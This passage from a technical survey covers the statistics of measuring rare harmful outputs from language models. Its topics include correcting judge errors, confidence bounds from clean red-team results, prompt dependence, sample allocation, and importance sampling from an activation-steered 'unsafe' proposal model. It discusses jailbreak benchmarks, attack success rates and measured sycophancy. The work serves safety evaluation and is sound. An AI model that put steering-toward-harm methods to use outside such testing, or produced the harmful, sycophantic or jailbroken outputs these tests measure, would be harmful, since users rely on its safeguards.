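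The same check applies to the experiment by Angell and colleagues, in which Olmo-3-7B gave at least one flagged answer to 17.9% of prompts after 10,000 samples each. A uniform false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce that figure, and an audit of a few hundred harmless answers could not rule out a rate that low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are fallible, but they report no human check of the flagged answers in the main text of their paper.

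The results also put an upper limit on the judge's error rate. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, nearly every prompt would have received a false flag, so the error rates from jailbreak audits do not apply to this experiment. Most answers to plain harmful requests are probably simple refusals, which are easier to judge.

A single error rate shared by all the models would not explain the differences between them either. If every Olmo flag was false and the judge made the same kind of error equally often on Llama-3.1-8B, false flags would affect 17.9% of Llama's prompts. Llama's published total is 74.0% of prompts with a flagged answer, and reaching it would still require a correct flag on about 68% of all prompts. The large figures are therefore more robust than the small ones, unless the judge made many more errors on Llama's answers. That is possible, because *AI Security Leaderboard* found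 that its evaluator's false-positive rate varied between models.

These results cannot simply be multiplied by the 22% from *A Coin Flip for Safety* either. The share of flags that are real depends on how common harmful outputs are. With 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate, 95% of flags are real when a tenth of outputs are harmful, but under 2% are real when one in 10,000 is harmful. The effect of false flags on an at-least-one rate also depends on the number of flags per prompt. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being real, the chance of at least one real harmful answer would be 22% for a prompt with one flag and more than 90% for a prompt with ten.

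### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for q gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. In the example, (0.0050895 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) gives the true rate of 0.0001.

The calculation works here because the error rates are known exactly. Testers normally estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. If the calibration set gave a false-positive rate of 0.49% instead of 0.50%, the corrected estimate would be 0.00021, twice the true value. If it gave 0.51%, the estimate would be negative. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 1.9 million human labels.

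Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate that includes all three sources of sampling error:

variance = [q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. With a million judged outputs, 2,000 harmless calibration examples and 200 harmful ones, the estimate of 0.01% has a margin of about ±0.35 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity term, so judging another million outputs would hardly reduce it.

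The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with every corrected estimate. The error rates in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* imply a J of 0.457, so dividing by it more than doubles any error in the numerator. For rare harms, even a high J does not guarantee a useful estimate. In the example above, J is 0.895 and the margin is still 35 times the rate.

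When the judge flags fewer outputs than its estimated false-positive rate predicts, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comparisons of scientific reviews, sets such estimates to zero. A corrected estimate of zero can still miss real defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-service-style transaction agents flagged nothing in one batch, so the corrected estimate was zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

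Lee and colleagues show that the calibration set does not need the same share of harmful outputs as the test set, so testers can include extra harmful examples. But the judge must have the same error rates on both sets, and Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ between models. One judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. In simulations, using one model's calibration for another could make a comparison worse than using the raw scores, and in a test on real questions it reversed the sign of a difference.

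Other estimators use the human labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts from the harmful share in a random human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's labels on the larger set. According to Fiedler, a refined version of this method performed better than Rogan–Gladen in simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead limits the judge's possible error rates in advance. These methods cannot make up for missing examples of rare harm. At a true rate of 0.0001, a random sample of 2,000 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no harmful outputs.

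Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than applying the same number of human labels directly to test outputs. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a true rate of 0.0001, their condition requires the judge to label about 99.99% of outputs correctly.

### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

For rare harms, a better use of the judge is to select outputs for people to read. Reviewers check every flagged output, which removes the false alarms without anyone having to estimate the false-positive rate. They also check a random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed. If the judge flags F of N outputs, reviewers confirm H of them, and an audit of m unflagged outputs finds u harmful ones, the estimated rate is

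p = [H + (N − F) × u ÷ m] ÷ N.

In the million-output example, reviewers would read about 5,090 flagged outputs and confirm 90 as harmful. Suppose they also audit 3,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful. The estimate is then 90 per million, or 0.009%, but the interval must also allow for harmful outputs that were neither flagged nor audited. Finding none in 3,000 gives a 97.5% upper limit of 0.12% on the rate among unflagged outputs, or about 1,220 missed outputs. The corresponding upper limit for the confirmed flags is about 111 per million. Together, these give an upper limit of roughly 0.13% with at least 95% confidence. An audit of about 37,000 unflagged outputs with no harmful findings would reduce the allowance for misses to 100 per million.

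This audit matters even when the unflagged outputs look safe, because missed harmful outputs can outnumber detected ones. In *Escaping Alignment*, reviewers found 3 harmful outputs among 96 that both judges had passed. The test had produced 4 million outputs, nearly all of them unflagged, so this rate implies about 120,000 missed harmful outputs. The same audit implies about 29,000 harmful outputs among those that at least one judge had flagged. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate of the number missed.

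Audits often include equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, as *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did for the judges in its tests of attacks on AI agents. The only errors it found were false alarms, but it warns that there may still be misses outside the sample. A balanced audit is a sensible way to study both kinds of error, but testers must weight its results by the size of each group. In the million-output example, testers who audited 500 outputs from each group would expect about 491 false flags among 991 harmless outputs. Without weighting, the false-positive rate would appear to be about 50% instead of 0.5%.

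If the judge gives graded scores, testers can audit more of the outputs just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weight these results in the same way. They also need to check a random sample of the lowest-scoring outputs, because a judge can give a harmful output a very low score.

Resampling is another way to account for the errors in an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeatedly draws new sets of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity, recalculates the corrected rate each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For language model outputs, testers would resample prompts together with all their answers, since answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. This method fails when the audit found no misses, because resampling zero misses always gives zero. Testers then need an explicit upper limit like the one above.

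For an at-least-one rate, a prompt should count only if a reviewer has confirmed at least one harmful answer to it. Reviewers can stop reading a prompt's flagged answers once they confirm one. In the Olmo test, they would need to check the flagged answers for 56 prompts. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed count is a lower limit for those samples, because harmful answers that were not flagged could only raise it.

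Reviewers make mistakes, and these matter when most flags are false. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 5,000 false flags in the example, they would add 50 cases to the 90 real ones. Independent second readings of the confirmed cases would catch many of these errors, though some answers have no clear label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, chosen partly because automated judges disagreed about them, and settled their differences by discussion. They judged only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. Testers can report the rate twice, once with the ambiguous answers counted as harmful and once without them.

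## Measuring the rate by direct sampling

To measure a residual rate, testers draw answers from the model, have a judge label them, and divide the number labelled harmful by the number drawn. The calculations below treat the labels as correct, so any judge errors add to the uncertainty.

### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts. To learn about a wider class of requests, draw them at random from a written description of that class.
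2. Fix and record the model version, system prompt, temperature, truncation settings and maximum answer length.
3. Decide how many answers to draw before looking at any results.
4. Draw each answer in a fresh conversation with a new random seed.
5. Count the harmful answers to each prompt separately, and report the overall rate with an interval.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language based on a similar method. The tester writes a program that describes a distribution of prompts. The software draws independent prompts from it, counts each as one trial, and uses the number of acceptable responses to calculate an interval for the rate.

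Any of the settings in step 2 can change the count. A 50-token limit, for example, would cut off an answer that opens with a warning and turns harmful later. Even careful records of these settings can have gaps. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two open models through a commercial provider at temperature 0.2, with a limit of 768 tokens. They left top-p and top-k at the provider's defaults and did not record the exact model revision. Their software also added an instruction to one model's system message, even in runs without a safety prompt.

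Step 3 matters because the estimated failure probability can keep shifting as samples accumulate, as it did in a calibration run in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). A tester who stops sampling when the estimate is at a low point will report too low a rate, and the usual interval does not account for this.

### How temperature changes the count

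In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures. They found four harmful answers at 1.0 and none at 0.7, so a tester who used only the lower temperature would have reported no harmful answers.

The example has too few failures to show that higher temperatures generally raise the rate. If the two runs were equally long and temperature had no effect, all four failures would occur in the same run one time in eight. Lower bounds from the researchers' separate guided search were also higher at temperature 1.0 than at 0.2 for every prompt they tested, although a higher lower bound does not necessarily mean a higher rate.

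In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% under greedy decoding to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Yet across the models, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that answers at high temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Therefore, no fixed factor can convert a rate measured at one temperature into a rate at another.

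Labels varied a little even under greedy decoding, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent judging. Despite this variation, repeated greedy runs are still not independent samples.

Testers should sample at the temperature that users will get. A lower temperature can give a steadier result, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it because this changes the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, a test's average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 under greedy decoding. For rare harm, greedy decoding can give a measured rate of zero even when users face a small risk.

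### Turning a count into an interval

Suppose that a test finds 10 harmful answers in 10,000. The observed rate is 0.001, but models with somewhat lower or higher true rates could easily produce the same count. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with it. For x harmful answers in n independent draws, the ends of the 95% interval are:

- lower end: the rate at which x or more harmful answers would occur with probability 2.5%
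- upper end: the rate at which x or fewer harmful answers would occur with probability 2.5%

The upper end U therefore solves

sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) × Uᵏ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. A statistics package solves this and the matching equation for the lower end. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

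For 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues give this example in a footnote but print the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the lower end, instead of 1.8 × 10⁻³.

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | 95% interval, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |

The usual approximate interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For ten failures in 10,000 samples, it runs from 3.8 to 16.2 per 10,000, which is acceptable, but for one failure its lower end is below zero.

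When harmful answers are rare, the relative precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many of them the test finds. A margin of ±20% of the rate requires about 96 harmful answers. Finding that many takes about 96,000 draws if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 960,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

### When no answer is harmful

If the true rate is p, a test of n independent answers finds nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

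p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the upper bound on the rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% error allowance is at the upper end. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which puts 2.5% there and would give a bound of 0.71% for the same result. Researchers who publish a bound need to state which version they used.

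The bound is much weaker than "no harmful outputs observed" may suggest. The table shows how likely a model with a given true rate is to produce no harmful outputs in a test, and how many independent answers would reduce that chance to 5%.

| True rate | Passes 313 prompts | Passes 520 prompts | Answers needed for a 5% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 2,995 |
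| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 times would give no harmful answers to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time. The probability that a model with no harmful answers on the test has that rate is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible the rate was before the test.

### What a clean result can certify

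Kaur uses this last point to work out which claims a clean result supports. The argument compares two hypotheses about a model: that its harmful rate is p, or that it is half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against the higher rate if p is 1%, but almost none if p is 0.1%. If someone starts out thinking that the two rates are equally likely, a p of 1% gives a multiplier of 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. A p of 0.1% gives a multiplier of 0.77, which lowers the probability only to 44%.

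How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs a multiplier of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts for p = 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

Kaur then assumes that no feasible test has more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers would need other evidence for a harm this rare, but doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is.

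These figures are correct when recalculated, but they depend on Kaur's choices of alternative rate and trial limit. If the alternative is a rate near zero instead of half of p, halving the odds at p = 1% takes 69 clean prompts instead of 138. A limit of a million trials would lower the boundary tenfold. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million answers from each model, so computation alone does not set the limit, although their answers came from only 313 prompts.

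One of Kaur's main conclusions is that at a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The ratio is correct, but both results favour a lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate would produce two or three, so seeing only one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.15. Kaur notes later in the paper that a single failure can be evidence of safety. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher rate being tested is above about 0.27%, and a single failure counts against the model only below that.

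The same reasoning applies to attackers who adapt their prompts as they go, but then a whole campaign counts as one trial. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts for p = 0.1%. If the success rate against acceptable models is 85% instead, a failed campaign lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. Testers need reference models to measure these success rates, and Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish them.

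### When draws are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Sampling one answer to each of 520 randomly drawn prompts meets this condition even if some prompts are far riskier than others, because every draw has the same overall chance of producing a harmful answer. But benchmark authors often write several prompts on one theme or from one template, so the results for those prompts may not be independent.

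Near-duplicate prompts are the easiest source of dependence to check. When Larsen combined AdvBench with another benchmark and removed prompts with almost the same wording, 491 AdvBench prompts remained. With 491 trials and no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate rises from 0.57% to 0.61%. Some dependence probably remains, because comparing wording doesn't catch prompts that ask for the same thing in different words.

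A standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts carry as much information as 274 independent ones. The bound becomes about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for a clean result and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the risk vary between families. With the same inputs, that model gives about 0.8%. If all ten prompts in a family always passed or failed together, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%. Kaur's 0.57% is therefore a best case.

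Sampling several answers per prompt can make the measured rate look more precise than it is, because the unsafe answers may be concentrated in a few prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater drew 150 answers to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety benchmark. For Gemma 3n E4B, 0.63% of the answers were unsafe. If every answer had independently had that chance of being unsafe, about 61% of the prompts would have had at least one unsafe answer. Only 290 prompts (5%) did. Even if those 290 all failed equally often, the true standard error of the average rate would be more than four times the value given by the formula for independent answers.

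An extreme case shows where the error comes from. Suppose that testers draw 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts and find 100 harmful answers, all to the same prompt. Treating the 100,000 answers as independent gives

0.1% ± 1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 100,000) = 0.1% ± 0.02%.

Miller recommends calculating a rate for each prompt and working out the standard error from those. Here one prompt has a rate of 10% and 99 have a rate of zero. The standard deviation of the 100 rates is one percentage point, so the result is

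0.1% ± 1.96 × 1% ÷ √100 = 0.1% ± 0.2%.

The margin is ten times as wide. The narrow interval is about right if the testers care only about these 100 prompts, since another 1,000 answers to each would give nearly the same average. It is too narrow for other prompts from the same source, because the sample included just one risky prompt and might easily have included none or three.

The wider interval is still a rough guide, because it extends below zero and depends on a single prompt. When one prompt in 100 is risky, a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. If each risky prompt had a 10% risk of producing a harmful output, the average rate could be as high as 0.5%. Resampling the prompts doesn't fix this, because 37% of the resampled sets would leave out the risky prompt and give a rate of zero.

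The same distinction applies when a test finds no failures. Zero failures in 100,000 answers to 100 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.003% on the average failure rate for those prompts. For new prompts, it shows only that risky prompts probably make up less than 3% of the source they are drawn from.

If prompts also come in families, testers need to treat each family as a single unit when they calculate the standard error. Miller found that doing this tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 groups, below which the usual correction tends to give standard errors that are too small. Even 50 may not be enough for rare harm, because the relevant count is the number of groups that contain failures.

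Testers don't always say whether they counted prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. If the four cases are prompts, the rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The number of harmful answers, which the card doesn't give, could then be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

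### More prompts or more samples

Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between adding prompts and drawing more answers to each. Miller gives the variance of the estimated average rate for n prompts with K answers each:

variance = (V + W ÷ K) ÷ n.

V is the variance in risk between prompts, and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. More prompts reduce both terms, but more answers per prompt reduce only the second. The table applies the formula to a budget of 100,000 answers and a source in which one prompt in 100 has a 10% risk of a harmful answer and the rest have none. The last column is for a different kind of prompt, which gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 times. It shows the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer if that prompt is in the test.

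| Prompts × answers each | Margin for the average rate of 0.1% | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | ±0.20% | 63% |
| 1,000 × 100 | ±0.06% | 10% |
| 10,000 × 10 | ±0.03% | 1% |
| 100,000 × 1 | ±0.02% | 0.1% |

Sampling one answer to each of many prompts is the best way to estimate the average rate. Finding out which prompts can fail, or measuring the query-level risk of a particular prompt, takes many answers per prompt.

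Good prompts often cost more than answers, so it can be more efficient to sample more answers per prompt. If a new prompt costs as much as c answers, the most efficient number of answers per prompt for estimating the average is √(c × W ÷ V). In this example W is about nine times V, so with c = 100 the best number is about 30.

### Three samples or thousands

Recommendations on how many times to repeat a prompt differ widely. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, drew one to five answers per prompt from four small models. The measured success rate rose with each additional answer, but most of the increase came early. They conclude that about three answers offer a good balance between computation and coverage.

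This result is weak evidence about rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 0.5% chance of failing at least once in five, so the experiment could hardly have detected such prompts. The increase also has to slow as samples accumulate, because the prompts most likely to fail tend to do so first. With three answers per prompt, the study recorded only 16 successes for one model and 4 for another, and it used simple heuristic rules to decide what counted as a success.

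Sampling three answers to a prompt gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure only if the prompt's failure rate is at least 63%. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three answers. Those answers were generated at temperature 0, so each set of three was probably close to one answer repeated.

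Larsen also recommends small samples, with one answer under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when combining temperatures. He judges a sample size by how often its label agrees with the label based on many samples. That is a sensible way to find a model's usual response to a prompt, but if the model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, a small sample will probably miss the one harmful answer.

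By contrast, Angell and colleagues found that some prompts produced a harmful answer only after thousands of samples. Broadwater and Broadwater compared five answers per prompt with a separate run of 150, and their results help explain the disagreement.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
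| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

The average rate barely changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. With thousands of prompts, a few answers to each are enough to estimate the average rate but not to find most of the prompts that can fail.

### Choosing which prompts to resample

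Drawing thousands of answers to every prompt is wasteful if most of the risk comes from a few prompts. Neyman allocation instead gives each prompt a share of the budget in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. In the ten-prompt example from the start, where nine prompts have a risk of 0.00001 and one has a risk of 0.01, the risky prompt would get 78% of the answers. The estimated average risk would then be as precise as one from six times as many answers split evenly among the prompts.

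Testers don't know the standard deviations in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluations, proposes estimating them in a pilot round, then using the estimates to divide the remaining budget among the prompts in a second round. When harm is rare, a prompt may produce no failures in the pilot. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more answers. With ten pilot answers, this would happen about 90% of the time to a prompt with a 1% risk of failure per answer. Testers can avoid this by giving every prompt a minimum share of the remaining budget.

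Methods that update the allocation after every answer can also leave some prompts unsampled. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested one such method on JailbreakBench. When the budget equaled the number of prompts, the method sampled only 26% of them, and the estimate relied entirely on prior assumptions for the rest. The method needed a budget four times the number of prompts to sample them all.

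*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead chooses prompts at random with unequal probabilities. It predicts how many answers each prompt will take to evaluate and, when the total number of answers is tightly limited, gives prompts that need more answers a lower chance of selection. A prompt that needs 100 times as many answers as another has a tenth of its chance. Since testers know these probabilities, they can weight the results to correct for the unequal selection.

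Broadwater and Broadwater aim instead to find as many failing prompts as possible. They start by collecting five answers to every prompt. They then train a classifier on the results to identify which features of a prompt's wording and meaning are associated with failure, and use it to rank the prompts that have not failed yet. Testers spend the rest of their budget on the highest-ranked prompts. To check the ranking, the researchers scored each prompt with a classifier trained on other groups of prompts, then compared the scores with the separate run of 150 answers.

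Qwen had no failures in its first five answers to each of 4,923 prompts, but 790 of these prompts (16%) failed in the longer run. Among the top-ranked tenth, 201 of 493 (41%) failed, which is 2.54 times the overall share (interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of the 561 top-ranked prompts failed, 1.87 times the overall share. A much simpler rule, which ranks prompts by their similarity to those that have already failed, did nearly as well, with factors of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma.

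Following up only the top tenth of the ranked prompts for Qwen takes about 74,000 answers instead of 738,000 and finds a quarter of the hidden failures. The rest are further down the list, so a low-ranked prompt isn't necessarily safe. The evidence is limited to two models and mainly one benchmark. On StrongREJECT, the top tenth contained between one and three failing prompts in each comparison, too few to judge how well the method works there.

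The failure rate among the selected prompts can't be used as the average rate, because the method picks prompts that are likely to fail. To estimate both rates, testers can sample many responses to each prompt at the top of the list and the same number to each of a random selection of the remaining prompts, then weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of the full set.

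## Importance sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

If one in a million answers is harmful, direct sampling would need about 96 million answers to estimate that rate with a margin of ±20%. Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal model, an altered copy of the tested model that produces harmful outputs more often. Testers then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by how likely the tested model was to produce it relative to the proposal model.

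### Deriving the estimate

The query-level risk Q(c) is the sum of P(x | c) over all harmful answers x. Let q(x | c) be the probability that the proposal model gives answer x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q leaves the sum unchanged:

Q(c) = sum over all x of q(x | c) × [P(x | c) ÷ q(x | c)] × h(x; c).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal model. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w(x). Testers draw k answers from the proposal model, have the judge label them, and calculate

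estimated Q(c) = [w(x₁) × h(x₁; c) + … + w(xₖ) × h(xₖ; c)] ÷ k.

Harmless answers contribute zero, but they still count towards k. To calculate an answer's weight, testers run both models over its text and compare the token probabilities. The tested model's probabilities must reflect the temperature and truncation settings under which the testers want to measure the rate of harmful outputs.

The estimate is correct on average if the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. If the proposal model gives a harmful answer zero probability, that answer is never drawn and the estimate omits its share of the risk. Angell and colleagues also require the proposal model to cover the harmless answers, but this is unnecessary because harmless answers contribute nothing to the estimate. A softmax without truncation meets both conditions, but top-k or top-p sampling in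 the proposal model can violate them.

The ideal proposal is the tested model restricted to harmful outputs:

q*(x | c) = P(x | c) × h(x; c) ÷ Q(c).

The ideal proposal is the tested model's distribution restricted to harmful answers. Every draw from it has the same weight, Q(c), so a single draw would give the exact risk. Testers can't use it directly, because its formula contains the risk they are trying to measure. They could sample from it by drawing answers from the tested model and discarding the harmless ones, but that takes as many draws as direct sampling. They can still aim for a proposal that, like the ideal one, makes all harmful answers more probable by the same factor.

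Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of the estimate into two parts that correspond to this aim. Their result is equivalent to

relative standard error = √([(1 − r) + D] ÷ (r × k)),

where r is the share of the proposal's draws that are harmful. D measures how uneven the weights of harmful answers are: it is their variance divided by the square of their average. A good proposal has a high r and a low D. Pushing a model harder towards harm tends to raise both.

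### An example that works and one that fails

Suppose the true risk is 0.0001. The proposal model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. The average is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, which equals the true risk. Here r is 0.5 and D is 0, so 500 draws give a relative standard error of √(0.5 ÷ 250), or about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need about five million draws to reach the same relative standard error.

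Now suppose the tested model also gives a second kind of harmful answer with probability 0.0001, so the true risk is 0.0002. The proposal model produces this second kind only once in a million draws. A test with 500 draws has a 99.95% chance of missing it. The estimate will then be about 0.0001, half the true risk, and the standard error calculated from the draws will still be about 4.5%.

The estimate is still correct on average because the remaining 0.05% of tests give estimates that are far too high. An answer of the second kind has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.000001 = 100, so one such answer among 500 raises the estimate to about 0.2, a thousand times the true risk. Including these rare overestimates, the relative standard error is about 2,200%, much worse than the 320% or so that direct sampling would give with 500 draws.

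### Building the proposal model

Angell and colleagues create their unsafe model with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs to make a behaviour more or less likely. They tune the strength of the steering, along with two settings that keep the proposal close to the tested model.

An importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. If the tested model gives every token of an answer 10% more probability than the proposal does, the weight is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 190 million after 200.

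The second setting mixes the two models at each token:

probability of next token = (1 − a) × unsafe model's probability + a × tested model's probability.

When a is above zero, the proposal can produce anything the tested model can, and no single token's ratio can exceed 1/a. The limit for a whole answer is much looser because the token ratios multiply. With a = 0.5, the weight could reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after ten tokens, and far more in a long answer.

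The third setting switches from the unsafe model to the tested model after a chosen number of tokens. From then on, both probabilities in each ratio are the same, so the weight stops changing. Switching works well for models whose safety training mainly suppresses the opening of a harmful answer, but less well if the tested model tends to recover and refuse.

To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They first draw answers from many proposals with randomly chosen settings. For each candidate combination of settings, they then calculate

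score = −(1/k) × sum of w(x) × h(x; c) × log[candidate's probability of x],

where w(x) is the tested model's probability of the answer divided by its probability under the random collection of proposals. The lowest score wins. It goes to the candidate that gives high probability to the harmful answers found so far, with most credit for those that the tested model is likeliest to produce. Up to constants, the score estimates the KL divergence of the candidate from the ideal proposal. Scoring a candidate requires no new answers.

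For each model, Angell and colleagues ran this selection on a tenth of the prompts, then used the selected proposal for all of them. It had lower error than every proposal they tested with a fixed steering strength, for all five models. However, covering a kind of harm that never appeared in the random collection can't improve a candidate's score.

### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five models from their 10,000-sample experiment. For each prompt, they compared the estimate from 1,000 proposal draws with the direct estimate from 10,000 answers, and most pairs agreed closely. They report that importance sampling matches direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate risks of around 10⁻⁴.

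They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), failures that ordinary requests can trigger. For each trait, they tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as showing the trait if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

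These savings count draws and not total computation. Testers must also build and select the proposal, and calculate each answer's probability under both models.

The comparison also leaves out the prompts with the lowest risks, because Angell and colleagues excluded every prompt for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For Olmo-3-7B, this removed 257 of the 313 prompts. The direct estimates for the remaining prompts can be too high, because one harmful answer in 10,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴ even if the true risk is 10⁻⁵. An importance-sampling estimate below the direct one is therefore not necessarily wrong.

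A later test gave less favourable results. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 1,024 samples. The table shows the average of five runs for three kinds of request.

| Request | Direct estimate, 10,000 answers | Harmful share of proposal draws | Importance-sampling estimate | Error |
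|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% |

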